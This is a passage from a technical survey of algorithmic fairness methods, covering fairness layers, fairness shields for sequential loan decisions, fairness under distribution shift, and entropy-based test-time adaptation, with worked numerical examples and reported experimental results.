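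Suppose the average scores are 0.70 in group 0 and 0.40 in group 1, and the tolerance is 0.02. With ten people in each group, the layer lowers every score in group 0 by 0.14 and raises every score in group 1 by 0.14. With eighteen people in group 0 and two in group 1, it lowers the scores in group 0 by 0.028 and raises those in group 1 by 0.252. The order of scores within each group stays the same.

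This is output optimisation, because the layer changes the scores but not the model's parameters. But the layer is also present during training, so the network learns to produce scores that are accurate after projection, much as meta-tailoring trains a model to perform well after it is adjusted. Troxell and colleagues prove that the layer removes the part of the training gradient that pushes against an active constraint and leaves the rest unchanged.

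The layer equalises average scores, but approval rates can still differ. If four people in group 0 score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and four in group 1 score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, both averages are 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 75% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Troxell and colleagues use averages because a constraint on yes-or-no decisions would make the problem non-convex and impractical to solve inside a network.

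They compared the layer with two alternatives: projecting the scores of a network trained without a fairness constraint, and adding a heavy penalty to the training loss. The comparison used 2,102 loan applications from the US Small Business Administration and required parity between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. All three methods met this requirement in all 25 random splits of the data, but the penalised network gave every business the same prediction. The layer's AUC was on average 1.46% better than that of projection alone.

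The difference was larger on images. The tasks included detecting smiles in CelebA photographs and telling whether people in FairFace were over 30. The layer beat projection alone with all five network designs, for example by 91.8% to 88.8% on smiles with one design. Penalised networks did no better than always giving the same answer. The layer also had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on batch size. With large batches, it did worse on six to eight datasets where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range.

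In another test, the network estimated the wages of 1,200 employees so that a company could find people it underpaid. The layer had almost the same error as projection alone. Troxell and colleagues criticise projection alone for lowering 319 of the network's estimates, by up to 5%. But their layer also projects the network's raw estimates, so employees have no less reason to ask how the layer changed their estimates.

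### Fair batches can add up to an unfair total

Suppose a lender decides on 100 loan applications on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. On Monday, 60 applicants belong to group 0 and 40 to group 1, and everybody scores 0.6. On Tuesday, the group sizes are reversed and everybody scores 0. The gap between the groups' average scores is zero on each day, but over the two days group 0 averages 0.36 and group 1 averages 0.24.

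Lemma 3.1 of Troxell and colleagues limits how large this effect can be. If every batch has a gap of at most $\epsilon$, the overall gap is at most

$$\epsilon + \Delta_p R\left(\frac{1}{\bar p}+\frac{1}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the overall share of group 0, $\Delta_p$ is the furthest that any batch's share lies from $\bar p$, and $R$ is the largest absolute group average in any batch. With a tolerance of 0.02, groups of equal size overall, shares off by up to 0.1 and averages up to 0.6, the bound is

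$$0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times (2+2) = 0.26$$

This is thirteen times the tolerance. The bound is nearly exact for logits, which can be negative, because averages near 0.6 in one batch and near −0.6 in another produce an overall gap of about 0.256. For scores between 0 and 0.6, the lender can tighten the bound to 0.14 by subtracting 0.3 from every score before applying the lemma, which halves $R$ and leaves all gaps unchanged.

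The extra term disappears if every batch has the same mix of groups. A lender that can wait could arrange this by holding applications until it has the right number from each group, but applicants who need an answer the same day may not accept the delay.

### A price on unfairness for small batches

Requiring strict parity in every small batch also greatly reduces accuracy. When Troxell and colleagues reduced the batch size on FairFace from 256 to 14, one person for each of the demographic groups they compared, the accuracy of one network fell from 76.9% to 59.4%, compared with about 55% for always giving the more common answer.

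They therefore propose an algorithm that lets individual batches miss the target and charges for it. The price $\lambda$ starts at zero. For each batch of $b$ people, the algorithm finds the scores that minimise

$$\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda\, b\, v(p)$$

where $v(p)$ is the gap between the groups' average scores in the batch. It then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_t\, b\,(v-\epsilon)\big)$$

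The penalty weight rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the tolerance and falls after one whose gap is below it. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the batch number. This is a primal-dual method, meaning that it updates both the solution and the penalty weight for violating the constraint.

Suppose the first batch contains one person from each group, with raw scores of 0.70 and 0.40. The tolerance is 0.02 and the first step size is 0.5. The penalty weight starts at zero, so both people keep their scores. Their gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.28, so the weight then rises to $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.28 = 0.28$. If the next batch has the same raw scores, this weight is high enough to close the gap, and both people get 0.55.

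Theorem 3.2 states that, as the number of batches grows, the average of the batch gaps, weighted by batch size, ends up no larger than $\epsilon$. It assumes that every batch has some set of scores that satisfies the criterion, and the proof also requires bounded predictions. The proof shows that the excess over $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of batches, so halving that bound takes sixteen times as many batches. *Inference*, fairness_training's guide to its software package, states that there is no guarantee for any finite number of batches.

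The guide also warns that the average of the batch gaps differs from the gap across all predictions. On Monday and Tuesday, the batch gaps averaged zero, but the overall gap was 0.12. The average does limit the overall gap if every batch has the same mix of groups.

The experiments give little reason to prefer the priced version for its accuracy. Troxell and colleagues write that it can bring modest gains over strict projection in very small batches. But if their figures are read according to the switching rule in their algorithm, strict projection is more accurate, by 59.4% to 57.6% on FairFace with batches of 14 and by 76.5% to 75.1% on CelebA with batches of four. Either way, changing the algorithm matters much less than using a larger batch.

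Troxell and colleagues describe the method as suitable for arbitrarily small batches, but a batch of one person has no gap between groups to measure. If the lender counts the missing gap as zero, the algorithm never changes a score. The average gap across batches is then zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds however unequally the lender treats the groups. According to the package guide, users should make sure that both groups are present in a batch, because the solver may otherwise fail. A lender that decides on one person at a time needs to measure the gap across decisions.

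### Counting decisions as they happen

Two quantities matter in a sequence of decisions. One is the imbalance in the decisions already made, which the lender can read off its counts. The other is the system's underlying tendency, meaning the probability with which it approves people from each group. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, review ways to estimate the tendency while a system runs. If the approval probability for a group is constant, then after $n$ decisions it lies within

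$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.14 after 100 decisions and 0.014 after 10,000.

The formula applies to an estimate checked at one time chosen in advance. A lender that checks the estimate after every decision has many chances to be misled, so it needs a wider margin that covers all the checks together. A second formula in the same review gives a margin of 0.28 after 100 decisions and 0.031 after 10,000.

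*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) built monitors for systems in which each event may depend on the previous one, including a simulated bank. The monitors updated their estimates in less than a millisecond after each observation. Like Clemont, they need no access to the model, but a lender that adapts its model to each person would have to check that the monitors' assumptions about the sequence still hold. Without any such assumption, nobody can estimate long-run fairness from past decisions because, as Cano and colleagues point out, a system that always gives one answer looks the same so far as one that will later switch to the other.

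A monitor only gives warnings, and even a fair system will sometimes need correction. If a lender approves every applicant with probability 0.5 and sees 50 applicants from each of two groups, the approval rates will differ by chance by more than 10 percentage points in about 27% of such sequences.

### A shield that overrules decisions

The fairness shields of Cano and colleagues correct a model's decisions directly. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overruling it, and then makes the final decision. The lender sets a horizon, such as 100 decisions, and a tolerance for the gap in approval rates between groups at that point. The shield must meet the tolerance in every possible sequence, and it does so at the lowest expected cost.

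To find that policy, Cano and colleagues work backwards from the horizon. Let $c$ stand for four counts: how many people from each group have applied, and how many of them the lender has approved. At the horizon, the future cost $V(c)$ is zero if the gap is within the tolerance and infinite if it isn't. Before the horizon,

$$V(c) = \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,\min\big\{V(c_{\text{follow}}),\; V(c_{\text{overrule}}) + \text{cost}(x)\big\}$$

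where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next person has group, recommendation and cost $x$, and the two options lead to different counts. The infinite values spread backwards and rule out every decision from which some future arrivals would make a violation unavoidable.

A calculation over all possible sequences would grow exponentially with the horizon, but sequences with the same counts can be treated as one from that point on. This makes the calculation polynomial, and for a horizon of 100 it took about one second and 30 megabytes of memory. The probabilities $\theta(x)$ affect only the expected cost, so if the lender estimates them badly, the shield will overrule more decisions than necessary but will still guarantee fairness.

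A shield may have to act early in a sequence. Suppose four people apply, the tolerance is 0.2, and the first two applicants belong to group 0. The model approves the first and would refuse the second. If the shield allowed the refusal, the third applicant could belong to group 0 and the fourth to group 1. The approval rate would be 33% or 67% in group 0 and 0% or 100% in group 1, so the gap would be at least 33 percentage points. The shield must therefore approve the second applicant, although nobody from group 1 has applied yet. It must also approve the third, and the fourth unless all four belong to group 0.

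Longer horizons give the shield more flexibility, and Cano and colleagues expect such extreme cases to be rare in most applications. But a very small group can still cause problems. In their bank marketing dataset, one of the two age groups contains 2.6% of the people. If only one member of that group appears among 100 applicants, the group's approval rate is either 0% or 100%. With a tolerance of 0.1, the shield then has to keep the approval rate for the other 99 below about 10% or above about 90%, respectively.

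Cano and colleagues tested shields on four datasets, with models trained by five methods, four of which were designed for fairness. Without a shield, demographic parity failed at the horizon in 44% of cases and equal opportunity in 65%, but neither failed in any case with a shield.

The loss of accuracy depended on the fairness criterion. With a tolerance of 0.1, shields for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every case, and often by less than 2%. For equal opportunity, the loss was about 2% to 3% on the bank data but 52% to 54% on the German credit data with sex as the protected attribute, which is large enough to make a yes-or-no model useless. The shields may have reduced accuracy more than necessary. Cano and colleagues applied the same penalty to every intervention, however confident the model was, and set the shield to assume that approvals and refusals were equally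 likely. Most shielded sequences also ended well within the tolerance.

### From one period to the next

A regulator might check a lender every quarter, each time looking at all decisions so far. The simplest approach is to restart the same shield each quarter, but decisions that are fair within each quarter can be unfair overall, as with batches. Suppose one person from group 0 and 49 from group 1 apply in the first quarter, and the lender refuses them all. In the second quarter, 49 from group 0 and one from group 1 apply, and the lender approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the lender has approved 98% of group 0 and 2% of group 1.

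Cano and colleagues prove that restarting the shield works if each period contains the same number of people from both groups. They also offer two other versions. One keeps both groups' approval rates inside a fixed band, such as 40% to 50%. If a group's rate is inside the band in every period, its overall rate must be inside too. But with a band this wide, the shield needs at least ten people from each group in every period, and it doesn't intervene in periods with fewer from either group. The other version computes a new shield at the start of each period, based on all past decisions. Its guarantee requires enough people from both groups in total. With a tolerance of 0.1 and no imbalance so far, 20 from each group are enough.

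They ran each version for ten periods of 50 decisions.

| Version | Condition met, demographic parity | Fair, demographic parity | Condition met, equal opportunity | Fair, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted each period | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Recomputed each period | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

The recomputed shield was fair in every run, even where its condition did not hold, and it usually reduced accuracy less than the others did. The restarted shield also did well, but its theorem never applied, so the evidence for it is experimental and carries no guarantee.

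### Random intervention that grows with the imbalance

Deterministic shields intervene only when the gap between group rates is close to a limit, so the gap tends to stay near that limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler method. Let $M$ be group 0's approval rate so far minus group 1's. An energy function $\zeta(M)$ is zero at a chosen pivot and rises on both sides of it. The shield accepts any decision that would move $M$ towards the pivot and reverses any other decision with probability $\zeta(M)$.

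One suitable function with its pivot at zero is $\zeta(M) = 1-e^{-50M^2}$. When group 0 is 5 percentage points ahead, the shield reverses about 12% of approvals in group 0 and the same share of refusals in group 1. At 10 points it reverses about 39% of each, and at 20 points about 86%.

The gap eventually settles where the model's pull and the shield's pull balance. Suppose the lender's model approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. If the shield reverses a share $\zeta$ of the decisions that favour group 0, the approval probabilities become $0.7(1-\zeta)$ and $0.3+0.7\zeta$, so the gap between them is

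$$0.4 - 1.4\,\zeta$$

The gap settles at 0.1 only if the energy function equals 0.214 at that gap. The rates are then 55% and 45%, and the shield reverses 15% of all decisions if the groups are equally large. Theorem 7.1 gives the general condition and proves that the gap converges to the chosen value with probability one. A shield with its pivot at zero can't remove this model's gap completely, because it stops intervening as the gap reaches zero. To remove the gap, the lender would have to place the pivot slightly past zero, in favour of group 1.

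The short-term guarantee, Theorem 7.3, bounds the probability that the gap lies outside a tolerated range after $t$ decisions, and the bound falls exponentially with $t$. But the theorem requires the model's own gap to lie inside that range, so with a tolerance of 0.1 it does not cover the lender, whose gap is 0.4. Even for a model that qualifies, the constants are so large that the bound falls to about 5% only after roughly 24,000 decisions, assuming equal groups, a tolerance of 0.1 on either side and a shield that steers towards zero.

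The method for designing a shield therefore uses the bound only for the distant future. For earlier decisions, it calculates the exact probability of a violation by working through the possible counts. It then searches for the gentlest energy function that meets the lender's targets. The calculation requires the model's approval probability for each group. In a simpler setting with one rate to control, Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can estimate an unknown probability as it runs and still converge. If the probability keeps changing, a suitable shield can only hold the rate within a range.

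Their main comparison covers 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 people in each sequence. The figures are averages.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the sequence | Gap at the end | Decisions reversed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Restarted each period | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Recomputed each period | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

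The comparison is uneven because only the energy shield was set to bring the gap below 0.075 in the long run. The other two had a single tolerance of 0.15, and the recomputed shield stayed well within it with about a quarter of the interventions. For one model on the German credit data, the energy shield reversed fewer than one decision on average and ended with a gap of 0.095, so 500 decisions weren't enough to reach the long-run target. The comparison also leaves out accuracy. A random reversal can give a loan to the weakest refused applicant as easily as to one who just missed the threshold, so accuracy may fall more than one would expect from the number of reversals.

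### The guarantees compared

The table gives each guarantee for demographic parity.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit applies | How certain it is | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | Gap in average scores | In each batch, and overall if every batch has the same mix of groups | Certain, apart from rounding | Everybody's group, before any decision in the batch |
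| Primal-dual algorithm | Average of the batch gaps in scores | As the number of batches grows without end | Certain in the limit, with no figure for a finite number | Everybody's group, with both groups in each batch |
| Fixed-horizon shield | Gap in approval rates | After a set number of decisions | Certain in every sequence | The applicant's group, the model's decision and past counts |
| Recomputed shield | Gap in approval rates since the start | At the end of every period | Certain if enough people from both groups have applied | The same |
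| Energy shield | Gap in approval rates | At a given moment after an initial period, and in the limit | High probability at that moment, probability one in the limit | The same, plus the model's approval probability for each group |

Equalised odds and equal opportunity also require outcomes. None of the methods needs access to a model's parameters once the model is in use, so a lender could apply any of them to a model adapted to each applicant. The shields count final decisions, which include any effect of differences between the adapted models, so a group guarantee is easier to obtain than an individual guarantee for an adapted predictor.

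### Identical applicants who arrive at different times

Individual fairness requires two applicants with identical data to have the same chance of approval. The methods in the table can break this rule. In the primal-dual example, an applicant with a raw score of 0.40 kept that score in the first batch, while an identical applicant in the second batch had it raised to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses the first applicant and approves the second.

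The four-person shield is an even starker example, because the order of arrival alone decides whether two applicants from the same group get loans. The model approved the first applicant and would have refused the second, but the shield approved both. If the two arrive in the opposite order, the model's refusal comes first, and a shield that treats approvals and refusals as equally likely would let it stand. The shield must then refuse the other applicant too, for the same reason that it had to approve both before.

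These methods also use the applicant's group directly, so two people who differ only in group can get different decisions even at the same moment. If the lender adds a shield after FETA's vote, it can undo the equality between counterparts.

No shield design can remove this conflict because, as explained earlier, any useful method that guarantees equal rates in every sequence must let the decision about one person depend on other people. The lender can avoid this dependence by using a fixed rule whose approval probabilities are equal across groups, but the groups' actual rates will differ by chance. The gap often exceeds 10 percentage points with 50 people in each group but almost never exceeds 4 with 5,000, so the case for a shield is weaker when a regulator looks at many decisions.

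With the fairness layer, the lender can reduce the conflict by using large batches with a constant mix of groups. If the projection has only the parity constraint, two people in the same group and batch with the same raw score get the same final score. Differences between batches shrink as the batches grow, provided that similar people keep applying. The primal-dual algorithm can reduce the conflict because its dual variable changes more and more slowly. After 10,000 batches, a violation of a given size moves the variable by a hundredth as much as at the start. Applicants who arrive close together are therefore scored with almost the same value of the variable, although their scores can still differ because of who shares their batch.

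For a fixed-horizon shield, the lender can set a low penalty for overruling borderline decisions and a high penalty for overruling clear ones, so that the shield tends to reverse the borderline ones. Cano and colleagues suggest penalties of this kind but leave the experiments to future work. They also suggest using the shield to correct the recommendation that a human expert sees before making the final decision. The guarantee then holds only if the expert follows the shield.

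A lender could also prevent the shield from turning approvals into refusals. The guarantee at the horizon would still hold, because the shield could always approve everyone from the start. No applicant would lose a loan because of when they applied, but some would still gain one that way, and the lender would probably make more bad loans. This resembles Gupta and Kamble's one-sided rule but is weaker, because a later applicant may still be refused after the shield reversed an identical earlier applicant's refusal.

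With an energy shield, the conflict fades over time if the model and the applicant population stay the same. The running gap settles at a fixed value, so the probability of a reversal settles too. In the lender's case, that probability approaches 21.4% for approvals in group 0 and for refusals in group 1. Two identical applicants who arrive late in the sequence then have almost the same chance of a loan, though one may get it and the other not. By then the shield is nearly the same as Hardt and colleagues' fixed post-processing rule. Early applicants face most of the inequality because the running gap still varies widely when they apply, and the chance of a reversal varies with it.

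## What happens when the population changes and no labels arrive

A lender tests its model on past applicants and then uses it on new ones, who may be different. A recession can make defaults more common, a marketing campaign can attract younger people, and a new branch can change the mix of ethnic groups. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift. The lender sees new applications immediately but learns who repays only months or years later, if at all. Until then, it has to work out whether its earlier fairness results still hold.

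The answer depends on what has changed and what has stayed the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of applicants from each group | Everything within each group | Survives | Survives |
| How many people in a group would repay | What repayers and defaulters in each group look like | Usually drifts | Survives |
| Applicants' features (covariate shift) | The chance of repayment for given features and group | May fail | May fail |

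The first row is the simplest. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) describe a model that approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. As group 1's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%, the overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. They show that a rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. A lender that has achieved parity can therefore keep it under any mix, without knowing the new mix in advance.

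A proof that covers every possible input, like the one for FETA's vote among counterparts, still holds under all three changes because it doesn't depend on the population.

### A fall in one group's repayment rate

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* deals with the second row. Suppose that half of the applicants in each group would repay, and that the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Equalized odds holds, and so does demographic parity, because the approval rate in each group is

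$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

Then a factory closes in a district where many members of group 1 live, and the share of that group who would repay falls to 0.3. If the remaining repayers look like the earlier ones, and the defaulters do too, the model still approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. Equalized odds is unaffected. But group 1 now contains fewer repayers, so its approval rate becomes

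$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

Group 0 stays at 0.50, and a gap of 12 points opens even though the model has not changed. In group 1, the share of approved applicants who repay falls from 80% to 63%, so predictive parity fails as well.

When a group's base rate changes, its approval rate changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, here $-0.2 \times 0.6 = -0.12$. Parity therefore continues to hold only if this product is the same in both groups, either because the model is no better than chance or because the changes in base rate offset any difference in the groups' error rates. A useful model will normally lose parity when only one group's base rate changes.

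The theorem about equalized odds holds for any fixed rule that turns an application into a decision. It covers a tailored model if the system discards the adjustments after each applicant, but it doesn't cover a shield or a model that keeps its updates, because their rules change as people apply.

The weak point is the assumption that repayers and defaulters in each group still look as they did before. If the factory's former workers have low incomes but repay reliably, the group's repayers no longer resemble the earlier ones, and the true-positive rate may fall. Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal such a change. If the assumption holds, the scores of new applicants in a group must be a mixture of the earlier repayers' and defaulters' scores in some proportion. If no proportion fits, the assumption is false, but it can also be false when one does fit.

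### New base rates and new thresholds

A lender committed to demographic parity can restore it without waiting for outcomes. The method in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* estimates each group's new base rate, corrects the model's probabilities and then chooses a separate threshold for each group.

The calculation described earlier estimates the base rate here as $(0.38-0.2)/(0.8-0.2)=0.3$. Another method, expectation-maximisation, is iterative. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every applicant's probability to fit the current estimate, and uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. If the model gives approved applicants a probability of 0.8 and refused ones 0.2, and 38% are approved, the estimates run 0.5, 0.428, 0.383, 0.354, approaching 0.3.

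The correction multiplies the repayment odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, the group's new odds divided by its old odds. In group 1 this factor is $(0.3/0.7)/(0.5/0.5)=0.43$, so an applicant whose probability was 0.7 now has 0.5. The method then tries a range of approval rates, applying the same rate to every group. For each rate, it finds the threshold each group needs, and it keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error. Estimating the error needs no new labels either, because the old true-positive and false-positive rates still apply.

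The table gives results on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates swapped, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences between the groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model and thresholds | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds on the old probabilities | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
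| New base rates, probabilities and thresholds | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |

Resetting the thresholds accounted for almost all of the effect. This is expected because the correction doesn't change the order of applicants within a group, so approving the top 45% of a group selects the same people with or without it. The base rates are more useful for predicting how many errors each threshold will cause.

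Restoring parity also increased the equalized-odds gap fivefold. To approve 50% of group 1 in the factory example, the lender might have to approve 90% of that group's repayers and 33% of its defaulters, while the figures for group 0 stay at 80% and 20%. The adjustment restores parity, which the population change broke, by giving up equalized odds, which had survived the change. A lender therefore can't treat it as maintenance that returns the model to its earlier state.

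The full method reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 on income data resampled so that 15% of one sex and 40% of the other had high incomes. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In the synthetic tests, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. The method requires everyone's group membership, both to estimate the base rates and to apply the thresholds.

### Making predictions more confident

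The commonest label-free objective for adapting a model to a distribution shift is the entropy of its prediction:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $k$. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly across answers and zero when one answer has all of it. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Minimising entropy therefore makes predictions more confident. The hope is that confident predictions are more often right, but the formula does not measure whether they are.

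An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A model has given seven applicants a score of 1 and three a score of −1, and it approves anyone above zero. The system can add one number $b$ to all the scores, which it chooses by gradient descent on the total entropy. An applicant with score $z$ and approval probability $p$ moves $b$ in the direction of $z$ with strength $|z|\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.197 at first for each of the ten. Seven scores move $b$ up and three move it down, so $b$ rises. The three negative scores rise with it until they cross zero, and then they move $b$ up too. The system ends up approving all ten applicants with high confidence.

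A real network has many more parameters and can move different inputs in different directions, so a majority doesn't always take over. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) studied when it does. One of their datasets contains about 456,000 small images of breast tissue from five hospitals with different scanners and stains. They trained a network on one hospital's images to tell tumour from normal tissue, adapted it to unlabelled images from another hospital, and tested it on a fifth of the second hospital's images, which they had held out from the adaptation.

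| Trained on → adapted to | Truly normal | Predicted normal before | Predicted normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 → hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 → hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Entropy minimisation corrected most of a moderate initial skew, but when the skew was severe, the network ended up classifying every image as normal and missed every tumour. Similarly, the network labelled 25.5% of photographs covered in artificial fog as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards.

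Nielen and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the network represents images. Training places images of tumours and normal tissue in two clusters on either side of a decision boundary. With a new scanner, many tumour images land on the normal side and merge with the normal images. The adaptation usually changes only scales and shifts inside the network, so the boundary stays where it was, and each step pulls the merged cluster closer together on the normal side.

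Their remedy divides each image's entropy by the share of images that receive the same predicted answer. In the ten-applicant example, this gives each approved person a weight of 0.71 and each refused person 1.67. The seven approvals and three refusals then pull equally hard in opposite directions, so $b$ stays at zero. On the hospital images, the remedy raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two kinds of tissue, from 87.4% without adaptation to 96.5%. Ordinary entropy minimisation reached 87.9%, because it failed completely for many pairs of hospitals. On brain scans with three types of tumour, however, one network's balanced accuracy fell slightly with the remedy, from 37.2% to 36.5%.

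The weights give every answer the same total influence, whatever its true frequency. This suits the hospital data, where about half of the images show tumours. But if 85% of a lender's applicants would repay, a large majority of approvals would not indicate a fault. Nielen and colleagues say their estimate of the predicted shares may become less reliable when the labels are imbalanced.

A lender that resets its model after each applicant avoids the collapse, but entropy minimisation then does very little. For a single yes-or-no decision, a small enough step raises the model's confidence in its existing answer but can't reverse that answer.

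### Skew between answers and disparity between groups

The medical study measures skew between answers, such as "normal" and "tumour". Its main results don't compare patients by sex, age or race. This skew can fall while demographic disparity rises, and vice versa.

Suppose the ten applicants include five from each group, and the three refused are one person from group 0, just below the threshold, and two from group 1, further below it. The approval rates are 80% and 60%. As $b$ rises, the person from group 0 crosses first, and the rates become 100% and 60%. When the other two cross, both rates are 100%. The gap between groups first doubles and then vanishes, while the skew towards approval grows throughout. A lender that monitored only the gap would see no disparity and would miss that the model had collapsed into approving everyone.

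There is some direct evidence that label-free adaptation can reduce demographic disparity, but with another objective. In *Temporal Consistency based Test Time Adaptation*, Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues updated part of a gender classifier so that its predictions agreed across frames of face videos. They report significantly smaller disparities between skin tones, ages and lighting conditions. Agreement between frames is a useful signal because a person's gender doesn't change during a short video. A loan application has no frames, but a lender could compare predictions on slightly altered copies of it.

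### Matching the groups on unlabelled applicants

Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, combined entropy minimisation with an explicit fairness objective. They had a labelled training set and a much smaller set of unlabelled test cases whose group membership they knew. Equalized odds was their goal, but they couldn't compute it on the test cases without labels. They therefore made the two groups' internal representations similar instead. Their method chooses the network's parameters to minimise

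$$\text{training loss} + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-r(x_i)}\,H\big(f(x_i)\big) + \lambda_2\, W(\text{group 0},\, \text{group 1})$$

The sum runs over the $m$ unlabelled cases. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations of those cases, a relative of the Earthmover distance that Dwork and colleagues used. The function $r(x)$ estimates how common a case like $x$ is in the training data compared with the test data. If such cases are three times as common in training, the entropy has a weight of $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. If they hardly occur in training, the weight is close to 1. This weighting encourages confidence mainly where the system has few labelled examples to learn from.

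A second small network learns $r$. It is trained to maximize the weighted entropy while keeping the average of $r$ over the test cases and the average of $1/r$ over the training cases both equal to 1, as they must be for any true ratio. Learning $r$ directly avoids estimating the two populations separately, which is difficult with few cases and many features. The objective includes the training loss throughout, which would be high for a constant prediction.

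Havaldar and colleagues prove that the expected loss in the new population is at most the training loss plus $\epsilon$ times the weighted entropy. The factor $\epsilon$ must be at least the largest ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the model gives it. If the model gives some applicants a 1% chance of repaying and the true chance is 50%, $\epsilon$ is at least 50 and the bound is too loose to be very useful. The theorem concerns prediction loss and doesn't bound unfairness.

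The matching term also pushes toward demographic parity, a slightly different target from equalized odds. If the two groups' representations had exactly the same distribution, their predictions would too. When base rates differ, a useful model can't satisfy both criteria, so a very large $\lambda_2$ would work against equalized odds, though a moderate one can still help.

The method was tested on four standard datasets, with 50 runs on each, by placing people with unusual combinations of features mostly in the test set. On the Adult income data, its error was about 15% and its equalized-odds gap was almost 0.075, and no competing method matched both figures. On most of the datasets, its gap was 1.3 to 2 times smaller than those of the other methods at the same accuracy.

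The experiments also covered a shift in only one group, as might happen when the training data include few of its members. Matching the groups is risky here if the classifier learns only from the old labels, because it moves the changed group into a region where all the labelled examples come from the other group. The classifier then judges the changed group's members by the other group's standard. The weighted entropy is meant to counter this. In this setting, the method roughly halved the gap on two datasets with similar error, but on a third an ordinary network did about as well.

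This is close to the 2021 suggestion, but it makes one adjustment for a whole batch, as in the tuning experiment of Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues. The evidence for fairness comes from experiments, and each applicant's result again depends on who else is in the batch.

### "Fair" adaptation of image and language models

Several papers from 2026 describe their methods for adapting newer kinds of model as "fair" or "debiasing". Two concern CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

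Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, adapt CLIP to one picture at a time. In their example, CLIP may mistake a green sleeping bag on grass for a tank, because tanks are also green and often stand on grass. The system makes 64 versions of the picture and uses the most confident predictions to choose ten candidate answers. It then covers parts of the picture to find regions that support two candidates at once. Two gradient steps adjust the numerical form of the phrases describing the candidates so that the shared region favours neither, while a penalty keeps the phrases close to their original meaning.

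"Fair" here means balanced between objects. Yun and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.8% across ten specialised datasets. Much of that gain comes from one dataset of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 23.9% to 34.2%. Without that dataset, the average is 69.4%, the same as for an older method that minimises entropy. Accuracy fell by about two points on two datasets where CLIP was already good, which suggests that balancing the evidence can do harm when there is little imbalance to correct.

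Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, address CLIP's preference for objects that were common in its training data. They also make 64 versions of a picture, then average the predictions for the most confident ones without changing any parameters. To measure confidence, they replace ordinary entropy with

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k^{\,q_k}}{1-q_k}$$

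where each object has its own $q_k$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $q_k$ makes a low probability count for more. The system sets these values from its own predictions on earlier pictures, so an early mistake can influence later ones. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, but it was already 71.1% with ordinary entropy and the rest of the method. For the 50 rarest objects, the average confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.36. Neither paper measured how CLIP treats people of different groups.

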